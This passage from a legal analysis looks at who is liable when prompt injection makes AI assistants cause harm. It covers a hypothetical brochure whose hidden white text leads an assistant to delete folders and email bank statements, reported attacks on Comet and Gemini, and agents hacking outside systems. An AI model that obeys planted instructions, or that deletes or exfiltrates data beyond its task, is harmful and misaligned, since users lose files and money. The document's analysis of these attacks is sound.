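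Thieves differ in intent from most people who put injected instructions on web pages, such as a forum owner who tells AI visitors to return random numbers. Peter also thinks that whoever wrote the original message is not automatically responsible for everything the assistant does afterwards. If an assistant responded to the forum owner's text by deleting a reader's files, it would be hard to argue that the owner intended that.

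### Does publishing text count as access?

Illegal access is the hardest of these offences to apply, because a content author may do nothing except publish a page. The convention's explanatory report defines access as entering a system, which doesn't include merely sending an email or file to it. Publishing a page involves even less contact with the system, since the user's own assistant fetches the text.

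A prosecutor could answer that the author used the assistant to get in. In many countries, a person who commits a crime through someone unaware of it is as guilty as if they had committed it directly. The same reasoning should apply to software, just as a criminal who breaks into a computer with malware has accessed it. In the Comet demonstration, the user had given the assistant access to Gmail, but nobody had given access to the person who posted the Reddit comment. Peter similarly says that a valid technical connection doesn't make every operation over it lawful.

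The prosecutor has the better argument when the assistant opens a mailbox and sends the contents to the author. The crime would then be the entry into the mailbox, which the author intended and used the published text to bring about. The argument is much weaker when the assistant only changes its summary, because the assistant had the user's permission to read the page and accessed nothing else.

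A recent American case shows that a user's permission is not always enough to make access lawful. Perplexity's shopping agent logged in to people's Amazon accounts at their request. In March 2026 a federal court temporarily barred this because, as PYMNTS reports, Amazon had not authorised the agent. By June the case was before the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. If a company can break the law while doing what the user asked, a stranger who misuses the user's access should have a weaker defence. But Perplexity operated the agent that logged in, whereas a content author only supplies text, so the ruling doesn't settle whether the author breaks the law.

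The law in that case, the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. According to Dickinson Wright, it also lets victims sue if they have lost at least $5,000. Another part of the act, which doesn't require access, applies to someone who knowingly causes the transmission of a program, information, code or command, and thereby intentionally damages a computer. An instruction that deletes files fits this description fairly well, though a court would have to accept that publishing a page counts as causing a transmission. Copying data may not qualify, because the act defines damage as harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems.

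Prosecutors can avoid much of this argument by choosing another charge. Under the convention, neither computer fraud nor data interference requires the offender to enter the system. Prosecutors would probably be safer using these charges than illegal access against an author who only published text.

The user might not recover their losses even if the author is convicted, and the police may never find an author who hid an instruction in an anonymous comment. The provider is much easier to find and usually has more money.

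### The provider: a German ruling on Google's AI summaries

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich issued the best-known recent ruling on a provider's responsibility for AI answers. It concerned AI Overviews, the summaries Google displays above its search results, which had wrongly linked two publishers to scams (The Decoder, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) adds that the summaries accused one publishing house of running subscription scams and operating under changing names.

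The court ordered Google to stop repeating the claims. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that each violation could bring a fine of up to €250,000. The order is an interim injunction, which is provisional and does not award compensation. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* reports that Google also had to pay 80% of the legal costs and planned to appeal.

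Search engines are normally not liable for the content of other people's websites. But according to the headnotes of the published judgment, LG München I (2026), Google's AI summaries were its own content, so it could not use the exemptions for search engines and hosting services in the EU's Digital Services Act. PPC Land lists three reasons in the judgment: the summaries were in Google's own words, they contained claims that appeared in none of the sources, and treating them like search results would have left the victims without a legal remedy.

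According to Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026), the court rejected Google's argument that users could check the results for themselves, as well as the argument that people generally know not to trust AI blindly.

The case concerned false answers rather than prompt injection, and the people who went to court were the subjects of the summaries, not users who had relied on them. The rejected defence, that users could check the answers, would be unfair to a publisher, which cannot make millions of strangers check what Google tells them. A user who relied on a false answer did have the chance to check it, and a court might take that into account.

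A small Canadian case comes closer to the user's position. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a discount, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal held the airline responsible. It also rejected the argument that the customer could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the website, because he had no reason to think one part of the site was more reliable than another. A person reading an AI summary can make a similar argument, though the chatbot's mistake did not come from an attacker either.

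It is unclear how far the Munich reasoning would extend to an injected instruction. Suppose a page contains hidden instructions for AI assistants to describe a rival company as a fraud, and Google's summary repeats the accusation. The summary would still be in Google's words, but the accusation would now have a source. That would help Google, because it told The Decoder that its summaries are designed to "reflect" information already on the web. The rival company could in theory sue the page's author, but that would be little use if nobody could find them.

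The law firm SKW Schwarz compares the Munich judgment with another decision that took a different approach. The firm considers that if people would understand an AI answer as the provider's own statement, the provider is generally liable as if it had written the answer. The false account notice in ChatGPhish might meet that test, since it appeared in ChatGPT's window and seemed to come from OpenAI. A court would still have to extend the reasoning from damage to a company's reputation to the theft of a user's password.

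### The EU's new rules on defective products

The revised EU Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) offers individuals a more direct claim. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, so no court has yet applied it to an AI assistant. Hennis (2026), in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, explains that the directive treats software as a product and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. A person harmed by a defective product has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between the two, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

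A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, a court must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product and any cybersecurity requirements relevant to its safety. Software counts as a product whether it runs on the user's computer or the provider's servers, so online assistants are included.

Two other rules in the directive matter for carriers. The manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced when a third party's act also contributed to the damage, and the directive's preamble specifically mentions outsiders who exploit a security weakness. But a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the victim's own fault contributed to the damage.

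### A deleted photo album and a stolen bank statement

The following example is hypothetical. Marta, a freelance translator in Portugal, starts using a new assistant in January 2027 and connects it to her email and online storage. She downloads a brochure about holiday flats and asks the assistant to summarise it. The brochure contains instructions in hidden white text to delete two folders and email her bank statements to a stranger. The assistant does both, then gives her an accurate summary of the flats. The stranger uses the statements to trick her bank and takes €3,000 from her account.

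| Marta's loss | Can she claim it under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Family photos, which cost €800 to recover | Yes, because the data was not for work |
| Translation files, which cost €500 to recreate | No, because she used the data for work |
| The private information in her bank statements | No, because a leak does not destroy or corrupt data |
| €3,000 taken from her account | No, because this is a purely financial loss |

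Even if she wins on every other point, Marta can recover only €800 of her €4,300 in financial losses. If she had a free backup of the photos, she might recover nothing. The directive also covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and damage to property that isn't used only for work. An injected instruction could cause such harm, as the researchers showed when they made Gemini turn on a boiler, but most of the attacks described earlier targeted private data. The directive therefore offers little help to victims of data theft, the main danger for users whose assistants can read their email and files.

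Marta may have other claims. EU payment rules generally require a bank to refund a payment the customer did not authorise, unless the customer was grossly negligent. EU data protection law allows compensation for a leak only if a company broke that law, and a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that it did.

The main dispute over the €800 would be whether the assistant was defective. The provider could argue that nobody is entitled to expect an assistant that is immune to prompt injection, since no complete fix is known. This is a reasonable argument against demanding general immunity, but Marta doesn't need to demand that. She can argue that an assistant asked to summarise a brochure should not be able to delete folders, and that the provider could have prevented this with one of the designs by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues.

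The provider would struggle to use the directive's defence for unknown risks, which applies only if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Researchers have known about indirect prompt injection since 2023, so the provider could argue that it was hard to fix but not that it was undiscoverable.

A warning would probably not protect the provider from liability either, because according to the preamble, warnings alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The provider also can't exclude this liability in its terms of service, so a clause making the user "solely responsible" would not affect Marta's claim for the photos.

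The provider could still argue that Marta was partly at fault, but it would need to point to more than her request for a summary. She could not see the white text, and summarising documents is a normal use of the assistant. The provider might have a stronger case if the assistant had clearly asked whether to delete "Family photos" and she had clicked "Allow". She might also lose part of her claim if she had ignored a security update that would have stopped the attack.

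The victim might struggle to prove the attack because the assistant did not mention the deletion in its answer, but the directive lets courts order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the victim has shown that it is likely.

Only individuals can claim under the directive. A company whose assistant deletes its records has to rely on its contract with the provider or on other law. Hennis gives the example of an agent that wrongly merges two customer records and loses one customer's history, a loss the directive would not cover because the data was used for work.

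### The Senate bill and the FTC chair's remarks

The United States has no federal law specifically on liability for AI agents. On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The announcement followed several incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems.

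MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes different standards for the two groups the bill covers:

- **Operators**, who run an agent, would be liable if they knowingly ran one that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss.
- **Developers**, who build an agent, would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew or had reason to know that it could hack and failed to provide reasonable safeguards.

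The federal attorney general and state attorneys general could also go to court to stop either group from committing hacking offences.

It is unclear whether a person using an assistant at home would be an operator. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Hawley wrote in a newspaper article that users should be liable when they deploy agents recklessly. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it. Someone who has never heard of prompt injection and asks for a summary of a web page would not meet that standard, even if the page made the assistant attack another company's server. An employer that gave an agent unlimited access after reading repeated warnings might meet it.

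The bill would do less for carriers when they are the victims. Its sponsors were concerned about agents that hack outsiders, but in most of the attacks described here the assistant used access its own user had given it. A user could try to argue that the resulting theft was a hacking offence but, like a prosecutor, would face the question of whether the access was authorised.

The bill has not become law. On 18 November Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) listed it among proposals that lawmakers might take up in the next Congress. If the current Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control the next Congress under a Republican president, and Crowell & Moring consider the scope and timing of any new AI laws uncertain.

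Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, discussed AI agents at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September. According to Hennis, Ferguson objected to describing agents as actors that "break loose" with a will of their own, and compared them to tools that do what someone has told them. He said that where companies had described their systems as beyond human control, later reviews showed that the systems had been following someone's instructions.

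This is a sensible answer to a company that blames its own agent, but it is less useful for prompt injection, where the assistant receives instructions from two people. Marta asked for a summary, and the brochure's author asked for the deletion. If whoever gave the harmful instruction is responsible, the blame falls on a stranger who may be impossible to find, and the provider that let the stranger's text control the assistant could avoid responsibility. Hennis, whose company sells AI training, takes Ferguson's logic to mean that a business often answers for the instructions its staff give. That reading suits cases where an employee gave the assistant a badly chosen task better than cases where the harmful instruction was hidden in a brochure.

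Ferguson also suggested that the FTC's powers over companies that fail to disclose data breaches could extend to AI developers. This might help carriers more, because the victim of an attack that succeeds covertly may not know about it. But these were conference remarks and do not bind the FTC or a court.

### Negligence and shared fault

Until lawmakers pass more specific rules, an American user who loses money will probably have to rely on general ones such as negligence. A person is negligent if they owe someone a duty of care, fail to take reasonable care, and thereby cause harm. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* suggests that negligence may become the main way to bring such claims because it adapts easily to different facts. The firm also expects claims that providers failed to warn customers about security risks. However, many courts limit negligence claims for purely financial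 losses, which may be a problem for these users.

A defendant cannot simply blame the AI. Baker McKenzie expects courts and regulators to look to the people and companies behind an agent (*United States Legal Accountability for AI Agents*, 2026). *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a Stanford white paper that reaches a similar conclusion about civil claims. In California, a law in force since January 2026 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault, so a provider could blame the attacker or the user.

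Most American states divide the loss by comparative fault. If a user loses $10,000 and a jury finds the provider 70% at fault and the user 30%, the provider pays $7,000. In many states, a user who is more than half at fault gets nothing, and in a few places even a small share of the blame can bar the claim.

The attacker's share of the fault can greatly reduce what the user recovers. Suppose the user loses $10,000 and the jury assigns 60% of the fault to an unknown attacker, 30% to the provider and 10% to the user. Some states would make the provider pay only its own share, $3,000, and the user would have little hope of collecting the attacker's $6,000. Other states would make the provider pay some or all of the attacker's share as well. The EU directive avoids this problem because a third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability.

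### What could a reasonable user have done?

American courts sometimes use a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that sank, in which Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Failing to take the precaution is negligent if:

B < P × L

A clerk might read in an AI summary that a supplier has changed its bank details. If calling the supplier costs $5 of the clerk's time, one such change in a thousand is fraudulent, and the invoice is for $50,000, then the expected loss from not calling is $50, ten times the cost of the call. A clerk who doesn't call in that case is probably negligent.

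The same reasoning usually favours a user who asks for an inbox summary. Reading every email first would be a large burden and would barely reduce the probability of harm, because the user still wouldn't see instructions written in white text.

A user who approved a dangerous command could point out that most of Anthropic's testers did the same. This is only a partial defence, because a court can decide that a common practice is careless. Judge Learned Hand did so in a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios, although few tugboat companies supplied radios at the time. Likewise, providers cannot excuse a missing safeguard merely by showing that their competitors lack it too.

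Courts expect more from people with relevant training or responsibilities. A lawyer should read an opponent's motion, and a programmer should perhaps recognise an obviously destructive command. The Justice Speakers Institute argues that even ordinary users can be negligent if they rely on AI for tasks beyond their own competence or the system's abilities. That could apply to someone who installs an unknown skill and gives it access to confidential files.

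A business that deploys an assistant has more opportunities to prevent harm than its employees do, because it can choose the product, limit its access and test it before anyone uses it. According to the Justice Speakers Institute, a business must act as a reasonably prudent organisation would, but it doesn't need to be an expert in software. Companies have had public warnings about prompt injection for years, so one that connects an email assistant directly to its payment system would struggle to argue that an attack was unforeseeable.

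An employer is also generally responsible for its employees' negligence at work. If the clerk pays a false invoice with a client's money, the client can sue the company, and having told the clerk to be careful is no defence.
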